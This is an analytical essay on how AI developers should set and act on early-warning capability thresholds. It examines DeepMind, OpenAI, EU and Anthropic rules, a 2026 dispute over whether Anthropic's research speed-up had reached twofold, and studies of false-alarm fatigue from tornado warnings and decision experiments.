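Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below what it calls critical capability levels. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. DeepMind judged that the model was still below the critical level but that a version released in the following months might reach it, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

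Of the company rules described here, this is the closest to acting on the upper bound of a projection, because it depends on what a future model might do. But its projection runs only to the next tests, not to the date when safeguards could be ready. If a developer in the running example tested every three months, an alert threshold that allowed for median growth between tests would be about 38 hours, far above the 8 hours at which the developer would have to start work.

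#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories define risk tiers, mostly by capability, and must include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and for safeguards that someone might get around. Signatories also have to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company whose forecasts have often been too low should use a wider margin.

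The Code also asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They have to explain their assumptions and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, so the Code provides for nearly everything an upper-bound rule requires.

However, the Code does not set the probability at which a company must escalate. Signatories must act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. One company might take "reasonably foresee" to mean a one-in-ten chance, while another might take it to mean more likely than not. A regulator could make the requirement much stricter without new forecasts by asking each company to state its probability in advance.

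### Thresholds narrower than the measurement error

All these rules assume that evaluators can tell roughly where a model stands relative to the threshold. Critics doubt this for OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model crosses that threshold if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 taking only four weeks.

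The objection is that nobody measures the pace of AI research well enough to identify a fivefold change. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the algorithms used in the main stage of training double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval). If efficiency later doubled every 1.5 months, the speed-up could be anywhere from threefold to more than ninefold. OpenAI also has not defined how to compare one generation with another.

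The objection is convincing about the exact level, but a fivefold speed-up in research would still be hard to miss. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. With the same relative error, a fivefold estimate would range from about 3.3 to 7.5, well above the normal pace. Evaluators might argue for months, though, about whether the speed-up had passed fivefold.

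The delay is a more serious problem. If "several months" means six, AI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before this test was met. At four weeks a generation, those six months would include about six steps as large as the one from o1 to o3.

OpenAI's framework contains a partial answer. Either condition is enough to reach the Critical threshold, so the company need not wait for months of data if it already has a superhuman AI researcher. The lower High threshold is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI intends to have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will require, so High provides a margin below Critical. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had not reached High.

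But the framework sets no test score for either the assistant or the superhuman researcher, so the early warning depends on OpenAI's own judgement. One proposed replacement is to halt when a model's time horizon reaches two months of human work, with an independent body deciding when that has happened. This rule would be clearer and harder for a company to bend. But two working months is more than 300 hours, about 20 times the longest horizon that METR can measure reliably with its current tasks.

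## What happened when an estimate landed just under its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. That is a smaller change than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, so measurement error can hide it more easily. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached a doubling. Its private estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Whether it had to act depended almost entirely on which part of the uncertainty range its policy referred to.

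### What the policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives two ways a model can meet the threshold. One is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, so this route played little part in the dispute.

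The other route is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic has to make three judgements about it, each worded differently in the policy.

| What Anthropic has to judge | Wording in the policy | What the wording suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the pace of progress has doubled | "observe or expect" | A measurement, or the central estimate of a projection |
| Whether automation is a substantial cause | "plausible" | An upper bound |
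| Whether the trend will bring still more acceleration | "seems likely" | A central estimate |

Because the threshold uses the word "expect", Anthropic can meet it by projecting a doubled pace before measuring one. But the policy doesn't say how far ahead to look or how confident the company has to be. The word "plausible" sets a much lower standard of proof, but it applies only to the cause of a doubling. Anthropic therefore has to be cautious about why progress has sped up, but can use its best guess about whether it has. Being cautious about both would make more sense for a rule meant to give early warning.

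A doubled pace means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold. Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double what comes out.

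The pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. The July revision dealt with a case that meets only the first condition. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI has kept it steady. The pace is then double what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because a steady trend gives no reason to expect a runaway one.

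That is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also made the threshold harder to meet, one week before the date the next Risk Report covered. Anthropic had already changed the definition in April, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision may have been an honest clarification, but outsiders have less reason to trust a threshold if a company redefines it while its own estimates are getting close.

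### The August report and its private version

Anthropic published the report on 14 August. According to a news story on Webull, the company said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company concluded that its models did not meet the threshold and rated the risk from automated research as low. It said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning better models no longer got noticeably better scores. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), described the rating as unchanged but held with "noticeably less conviction".

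Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version METR read was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from the numbers behind one of the company's leading indicators.

After a year at 1.97 times the old pace, a company would be only 11 days of old-pace progress behind where doubling the pace would have put it. In Anthropic's example, the combined gain would be about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

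The public wording, that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", reflected only the central estimate. A reader could reasonably have imagined that the best guess was 1.3 and that a doubling was unlikely. Publishing the estimate and its range would have let outsiders apply their own cost ratio while revealing little about how Anthropic trains its models.

On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. The two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Similarly, in its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk was very low but found the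 evidence for this inadequate.

Soon after the August report, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for them, dated 1 September, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, partly because the new model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". This is weak reassurance if the current trend is close to double the old one, because a model that keeps up with that trend leaves the company as near to its threshold as before.

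### METR's separate assessment for October

On the same day as its review, METR published a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. The review covers the July models and Anthropic's account of them, while the assessment is METR's own estimate for three months later. So an October estimate of 2 wouldn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August.

Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test results for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models for this work. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Brinsa, the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

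That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and what to assume about the difficulty of the tasks. When METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's time horizon projection had the same weakness.

METR's overall estimate was the twofold speed-up mentioned earlier, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. It covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The estimate also rests on evidence the public can't see. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret it.

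News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as development moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. So the public heard "not yet" in August and "twice" in November, although the central estimates behind the two statements were almost the same.

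### Three rules applied to the same numbers

The next table shows what a developer would have done with each piece of evidence if it had acted on the lower bound, the central estimate or the upper bound.

| Evidence | Central estimate | Range | Lower-bound rule | Central rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just under 2 | Above 2 is "plausible" | Wait | Wait | Escalate |
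| METR's calculation from one indicator | 1.97 | None given | – | Wait | – |
| Capabilities index, October | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Wait | Wait | Escalate |
| Same index, other assumptions | None given | 1.1 to 2.9 | Wait | – | Escalate |
| Most of METR's team, October | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 | Wait | Too close to call | Escalate |

The upper-bound and lower-bound rules each give the same answer in every case with a range. Only the central rule is sensitive to small changes in the estimate. With a best guess of about 2, a developer using the central rule could escalate or not, depending on how it rounds the estimate.

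If the index's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% interval and 1.9 is its median, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 40%. By the cost-loss rule, the developer should escalate if it thinks a late alarm is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false one. The probability could be lower for the August estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. If "plausible" meant a 20% chance, a late alarm would have to be more than 4 times as bad as a false one to justify escalating.

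A developer that escalated only once the 5th percentile reached the threshold of 2 would have waited much longer. If the errors were the same relative size as the index's, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.4. If the team's range from 1.3 to 3 is an 80% range, it would have to reach about 3.5. Anthropic would by then be making about three and a half years of progress every year, even though the alarm is meant to be early.

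The upper-bound rule, by contrast, can trigger too early. With the index's errors, the 95th percentile reaches the threshold of 2 when the central estimate is about 1.4. With the team's wider range, it reaches 2 when the central estimate is about 1.2, meaning progress has hardly sped up. A developer should accept such a sensitive trigger only if a false alarm would have minor consequences, so the choice of rule depends on what Anthropic would have had to do next.

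### What a positive finding would have set off

Under the policy, any model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable". The firmest consequence is outside review. If Anthropic redacts a Risk Report covering such a model so heavily that readers of the public version could not properly judge its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must examine the report. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. It then publishes its opinion of the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions.

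Anthropic let METR review the August report without declaring the threshold met, so in one sense it had already taken this step. But when a review is required, the policy has Anthropic ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. A reviewer that received it by 14 August would have been due to comment by mid-September, more than seven weeks before METR did. The public had only the "not yet" during those weeks, though the delay may have been worth it because METR was working on a much larger assessment at the same time.

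Anthropic would also have had to discuss whether it met the standards it recommends for the whole industry at this threshold. These include the roughly level 4 security described earlier and protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Since these are only recommendations, admitting a shortfall would have been embarrassing but would not have obliged Anthropic to stop.

The most serious consequences depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match their level of safety and delay development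 and deployment until it does.

Neither condition seems to have held in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's share-offering documents as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Such a company would struggle to show clear evidence of a safe lead. Mowshowitz also concludes from them that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Declaring the threshold met in August would therefore probably have led to an external review and some uncomfortable disclosures rather than a pause.

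This makes a fairly strong case for the upper bound. If the alarm had been false, Anthropic would have spent some staff time on a review that it was willing to arrange anyway. If the alarm was late, the company's own judgement of a fast-changing risk went without an outside check for longer than it should have. It is hard to see how a late alarm could be less than four times as bad as a false one.

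One argument against escalating on the upper bound is that a false alarm could do more harm than wasting effort on a review. Announcing that AI is doubling the pace of AI research, shortly before selling shares, could draw in regulators and might push competitors to race harder. But Anthropic could have avoided most of that harm by triggering the review when it could no longer rule out a doubling, and making the announcement only when it thought one likely. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it might be "sensible" to add earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements.

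### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast, and Cotra argued that these findings met the policy's main conditions.

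The condition about the cause is the easier one to accept. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from this the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI mentioned earlier. That is less than 2, but the policy requires only that a doubling be plausibly and substantially due to automation.

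It is more doubtful that the pace had doubled, partly because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. The policy instead uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. If Anthropic's rate over its fastest three consecutive generations was 10% higher than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 2 would be 1.8 under the policy, and 1.9 would be 1.7.

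Averaging, by contrast, could make 1.9 too low as an estimate of the current pace. The figure covers the whole year since October 2025, and if the pace was still rising during that year, it was above the average by the end. For example, a speed-up that climbed steadily from 1.4 to 2.4 would average 1.9, but the company would have passed 2 some months before the year ended.

#### Doubts about the measure

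The index may also measure the wrong things. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. It also raised the possibility that Mythos Preview was simply an unusually large model, in which case progress would slow again as computing power returned to its trend.

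METR's later evidence weakens the point about size, because METR saw the company's figures for training compute and ruled that explanation out. It also weakens the related idea that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue this, but the newer internal models make it hard to sustain. Adding those models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 in a recent system card to about 1.9. The suspicion about tuning is harder to dismiss, since outsiders can't test models that Anthropic hasn't released.

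Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, offers a more innocent reason for the gap between the two indexes. Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agentic tasks, while the top of Epoch's depends more on progress in mathematics. Todd thinks coding matters more for AI that improves AI, and would therefore watch Anthropic's index most closely. That is a good argument for using Anthropic's index as a warning sign. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and a benchmark with clear right answers measures little of that ability.

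#### Faster researchers and faster progress

Several people have tried to estimate the speed-up from the researchers' side instead. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and concise as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

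Even if Kwa is right, this is well short of Anthropic's threshold. In Cotra's model, better algorithms are only part of progress, because computing power also grows. In Anthropic's example each contributes half, so if computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same number of experiments takes 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range for the labour needed is 4 to 9 times as much, and perhaps 10 by now, because the easiest ideas are found first.

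By the same calculation in reverse, doubling researchers' output speeds up algorithmic progress by only about 1.4 times and total progress by about 1.2 times. In informal Slack polls in October, the company's staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up by about 12 times. Taken at face value, that implies a pace of about 2.2, just over the threshold. METR was right to treat the polls as very loose evidence, because people voted with emoji. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken about 19% longer.

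None of this settles whether the true figure was 1.8 or 2.2. Cotra's reading of METR's central estimate is fair, but that estimate is too uncertain to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's was too uncertain to show that it hadn't. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish, who shares the final decision on each Risk Report with the chief executive, defended the redactions as protecting trade secrets that might help competitors speed up. Disclosure does carry that risk, but much more so when it reveals how Anthropic achieved the speed-up than when it reveals only the size.

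### From "may imminently meet" to met

In the first week of November, shortly before METR published, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra. This differed from the August report.

The word "may" makes this a statement about the upper bound. Investors can sue a company that fails to warn them of a risk, while an unnecessary warning does it little harm, so companies tend to mention any plausible risk in such documents. This would explain why Anthropic told investors about a possibility that it had left out of its public safety report in August, although it had already called exceeding 2 plausible in the private version.

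The filing also doesn't fit the policy well. The policy counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so expecting its pace to double soon is enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic could be close to the threshold without having met it only if it considered a doubling possible but didn't yet expect one. It could have been in that position for months without the policy requiring anything of it.

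Later that month, as Zinner reported, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of a projection, which the word "expect" allows. The decision does not show that the July models had already doubled the pace, so Anthropic's August answer may have been correct at the time.

The August answer worked less well as an early warning. An upper-bound rule would have triggered then, about three months before Anthropic made its determination. At twice the old pace, those three months would bring about as much progress as six months had before. Anthropic also had forecasts of a future model's results to share with METR during an assessment that began that August. If those forecasts already pointed to a doubled pace, Anthropic could have declared the threshold met then, even on its central estimate.

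## Do frequent early alarms stop people responding?

An upper-bound rule would have given Anthropic an alarm in August 2026, about three months before the company declared its threshold met. The usual objection to such rules is that they raise so many false alarms that people stop responding. There is decent evidence that false alarms make people less likely to respond, but in experiments the effect is fairly small, and smaller still when the alarm comes with a probability. It is harder to say how a board would react to a few alarms a year.

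### Thirty-nine alarms in forty

Suppose a developer escalates as soon as the 97.5th percentile of its 12-month projection reaches the threshold. If the projection is well calibrated, the chance that a model will cross the threshold within those 12 months is then 2.5%, so 39 of 40 such escalations will be followed by a year without a crossing. If the developer uses the 90th percentile instead, nine out of ten will be.

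A developer that chose the 97.5th percentile because it considers a late alarm 39 times as bad as a false one has accepted this rate of false alarms in advance. The committee that receives the alarms may still find it discouraging. If it gets three unrelated alarms a year, there is about an 80% chance that none of the nine alarms in its first three years comes true within 12 months. That record would be almost no evidence against the forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually produce it.

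### False alarms and early alarms

A storm either produces a tornado or passes, and the next storm is a separate event. But a capability that keeps rising will eventually cross the threshold, so the danger can be real even if the alarm gives the wrong year.

In the running example, the 97.5th-percentile rule first triggers an alarm when the best model has a time horizon of about 2 hours. The 64-hour threshold is then five doublings away, so the median projection crosses it about 20 months after the alarm. The next table shows the chance that a model has crossed the threshold by various dates, assuming that uncertainty, measured in doublings, grows in proportion to the time ahead, as it would if the main unknown were the growth rate.

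| Time since the first alarm | Alarm on the 97.5th percentile | Alarm on the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5% | 10% |
| 18 months | 38% | 56% |
| 24 months | 70% | 80% |
| 36 months | 91% | 94% |

After one year the first alarm looks like a mistake, but after two it has probably come true.

People can also use this argument to excuse bad forecasts by describing a failed prediction as merely early. If progress stalls below the threshold, the alarm was false. A developer can guard against this excuse by writing down at the start when it expects capability to cross the threshold. In the example, the projection gave only a 9% chance of going three years without a crossing, so that outcome would be a good reason to distrust the projection.

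People may not distinguish an early alarm from a false one. Black and Ashley (2011) describe research in which tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while longer warnings were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. One possible reason is that people decide a warning was false if no tornado arrives soon afterwards. This is a guess, but if it is right, extra warning can do harm unless people know how long they may have to wait.

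### Tornado warnings and casualties

Tornado warnings are the best-studied case outside the laboratory, and about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and holding other factors constant. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

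That effect is large, but the evidence is indirect because the data covered casualties rather than what people did when they heard the warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done, within about a month of 17 weather events. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm rate over the previous three years. The odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in that rate.

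The people interviewed didn't seem to know that their warnings were often false. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true rate was above 50% in most places. Their impressions had no significant relation to the true rate or to what they did, so if false alarms changed their behaviour, it wasn't because they had tracked how often the alarms were false. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

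A larger study found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people across 12 southeastern states. The average participant's county had a false-alarm rate of almost 90%, but participants estimated it at 39%. The true rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it.

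Respondents were describing hypothetical behaviour and recalling past storms, so their answers are weaker evidence than interviews held within a month of a particular storm. The counties also had similarly high rates, which makes an effect harder to detect. Together, the three studies make some loss of response likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Even if the effect is as large as Simmons and Sutter estimated, that doesn't show forecasters should wait for more certainty. The two economists found that fewer false alarms and longer warnings had benefits of about the same size, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other. Forecasters later adopted a higher threshold for warnings anyway, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues,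 2015) found that missed storms, like false alarms, lowered trust in the US National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future warnings.

### Experiments with false alarms

Experiments can vary the false-alarm rate and hold everything else fixed. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer recommended salting when that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student's group. Its false-alarm rate fell from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest.

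LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full results for 354 participants. The next table shows some of these results. Compliance is how much more often participants made the recommended choice than people who had no advice.

| Advice | False alarms | Compliance | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt at 10% or more | 68% | +5% | $1,084 |
| Salt at 20% or more | 64% | +11% | $1,050 |
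| Salt at 30% or more | 60% | +10% | $1,033 |
| Salt at 20% or more, with the probability stated | 64% | +20% | $991 |

Roulston and Smith had suggested raising the warning threshold to win back people's trust. In this experiment, raising it from 20% to 30% made no significant difference, but compliance and decisions both improved when people were told the probability. With a 40% threshold, people trusted the advice more but followed it less, perhaps because too many freezing nights had come without a warning.

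The group with the most false alarms did no better than people who got no advice. Following their overcautious advice every night would have had an expected cost of about $960, which is less than ignoring it cost them.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, ran a longer game of 100 rounds, in which students could pay to avoid a possible loss. When the best choice was to depart from their usual one, students who saw only a recommendation did so 62% or 68% of the time, depending on the price of protection. Those who saw the probability did so 88% or 94% of the time. After wrong forecasts, both groups responded less to advice to depart from their usual choice, but no less to other advice. This matters for AI developers because their usual choice is to carry on, and an alarm advises them to depart from it.

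Each error had a small effect. With the number of rounds held fixed, one more wrong forecast lowered the odds that a student would follow such advice by about 9% if it came without a probability (a drop of 2.2 percentage points from 62% compliance) and by about 5% if it came with one (a drop of 0.6 points from 88%).

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, found a similar pattern among the UK public. Over nine rounds, some participants used a forecast system designed so that 57% of its warnings were false, compared with 28% for an accurate system. These participants spent less on protection after a warning, but the effect was small compared with that of the stated probability.

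None of these experiments tested a false-alarm rate near 39 in 40. People who keep responding when six alarms in ten are false might well stop at that rate. Lim and colleagues mention earlier research in which people responded to alarms about as often as they believed they were true. A committee that behaved this way would ignore almost every alarm triggered by the 97.5th percentile.

### How fatigue changes the right percentile

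A developer can count lost attention as part of the cost of a false alarm. Let R be the cost ratio without fatigue, and let f be the amount by which one false alarm lowers the chance that people respond to the next real one. If the next real alarm is as serious as this one, each false alarm costs 1 + f × R units instead of 1. The cost ratio falls from R to

R / (1 + f × R).

The table shows the percentile to act on for the two effects from Bolton and Katok's experiment and for a much larger one.

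| Drop in response after each false alarm | R = 9 | R = 39 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90th | 97.5th | 99.9th |
| 0.6 percentage points | 89th | 97th | 99th |
| 2.2 percentage points | 88th | 95th | 98th |
| 10 percentage points | 83rd | 89th | 91st |

Fatigue therefore limits the adjusted ratio to 1 / f, however bad a late alarm would be. If each false alarm lowers the response by ten points, no amount of harm from a late alarm justifies acting on anything above the 91st percentile. This is a good argument against choosing an extreme percentile just because the possible harm is enormous.

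Alarm fatigue is a poor argument for using the central estimate. With a cost ratio of 9, a single false alarm would have to lower the response by 89 percentage points before the 50th percentile became the right basis for escalating. The calculation also exaggerates fatigue by assuming that attention never recovers and that people treat every early alarm as false. But fatigue could change the decision in the running example. With a 16% chance of crossing, the developer should escalate if the ratio is above 5.3. A ten-point drop in the response would cut a ratio of 9 to 4.7, and the developer should then wait.

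### From sirens to boards

Alarm fatigue is most familiar from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound throughout a shift and prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings they have often seen before. Staff who investigated every alarm could not do the rest of their work, so ignoring some is partly a sensible way to save time. A board or safety committee that gets three alarms a year, however, has time to discuss each one and examine the reasons for it.

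Hurricane evacuation may be a closer comparison, because it is rare, expensive and disruptive. LeClerc cites field research suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again in a later emergency.

But even rare alarms can lose people's trust. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, participants followed the computer's advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. Almost 60% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. If directors lose patience as quickly, they would stop trusting the alarms within a year at a rate of three a year. They would also wait months to learn how each alarm turned out, and by then they might forget why they had approved it.

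Fatigue may also lead people to delay rather than openly refuse to respond. The siren in the town of Carnation has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Becker, who lives there, told Nautilus that at the next alarm they would have "waited to try to figure out whether it was real or not". A committee can do the same by asking for one more round of tests. When safeguards take a long time to put in place, this delay may be almost as bad as ignoring the alarm.

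Directors also have a financial reason to discount an alarm, because a company that delays a product loses revenue, perhaps to a competitor. A family that spends an hour sheltering from a tornado that never comes may feel grateful, but directors are less likely to feel relieved after a delay that proves unnecessary. If they then take the next alarm less seriously, an outsider can't easily tell whether they are tired of alarms or simply prefer not to act.

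#### The cost to whoever raises the alarm

A safety researcher who escalates at a 16% chance of crossing the threshold will appear to have been wrong about five times out of six. In the tornado interviews, 35% of people defined a false alarm as a warning without just cause, and some accused forecasters of lying. A researcher who expects that reaction may wait until a crossing seems more likely than not. The company would then be using the central estimate in practice, even if its policy was to use the upper bound.

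LeClerc notes that weather forecasters tend to warn too often because people generally consider a missed storm more serious than a false alarm. Staff at an AI company may feel pressure to warn too rarely, since their employer loses money from a delay while outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a late alarm.

A numerical trigger gives the employee some protection. The employee can report that the 90th percentile has reached a line the board chose last year without predicting that the line will be crossed. The board can judge the employee on whether crossings happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. A trigger such as "appears likely to cross" gives much less protection, because someone has to make that judgement and take personal responsibility for it.

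#### What AI companies have done

AI companies' behaviour so far provides only limited evidence. OpenAI made two precautionary designations for biological risk in 2025, which probably came early. A year later, it restricted its work with Astra within a day of deciding that it could not rule out a Critical ability, so the earlier alarms had evidently not made it unwilling to act. But those alarms were few, concerned a different danger, and required safeguards that OpenAI could apply without stopping its work.

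Anthropic's two revisions of its AI research threshold in 2026 are less reassuring. Even if they were only clarifications, a company tired of being close to a threshold could also revise it, so that the alarm stopped going off and the company never had to ignore it.

### Alarms that stay on

An upper-bound alarm about a rising capability can last for well over a year, so a committee may come to treat it as normal. An alarm that is only on or off also doesn't show how quickly the situation is changing. If the developer in the running example recalculates its 12-month projection every four months and progress follows the central path, the chance of a crossing within the next year rises from 2.5% at the first alarm to about 17% after four months, 50% after eight and 85% after twelve.

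Numbers seem to work better than colours or categories when a forecast keeps changing. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, gave 489 students seven successive forecasts for each of 40 storms. Those who saw a percentage understood the forecasts best, trusted them most and made the best decisions about taking shelter. Students trusted colour codes least, and confused how likely a tornado was with how severe it would be. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two more experiments in which colours caused misunderstandings.

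AI companies' labels carry a similar risk. A "precautionary High" designation could mean that a severe capability is unlikely, or that a fairly likely capability is only moderately severe. Adding a percentage and a date would remove the ambiguity.

Some permanent alarms cause no fatigue because nobody has to respond to them. Once a developer has made classifiers a standard part of its service, for example, they keep working even if the board forgets the projection that led to them. Fatigue is worst for steps that need a new decision each time, and those steps need a rule for de-escalating as well as one for escalating.

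### Keeping people responsive

The evidence is strongest for stating the probability, but a low probability on its own can discourage people from acting. In another of LeClerc's experiments, 286 students decided whether to buy special protection against a rare plunge in temperature. Buying it was worthwhile if the probability of the plunge was 17% or more. The table shows how many bought it with each type of forecast.

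| True chance of extreme cold | Temperature only | Temperature and probability | Temperature and comparison with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (protection not worthwhile) | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Students who saw the probability were the least likely to protect themselves, even when they should have. Those who were told how much higher the odds were than usual did much better, although many also bought protection they didn't need. Each student made this decision only once. They all saw a forecast temperature close to the danger level, so seeing a low percentage beside it may have reassured students who would have worried about the temperature alone.

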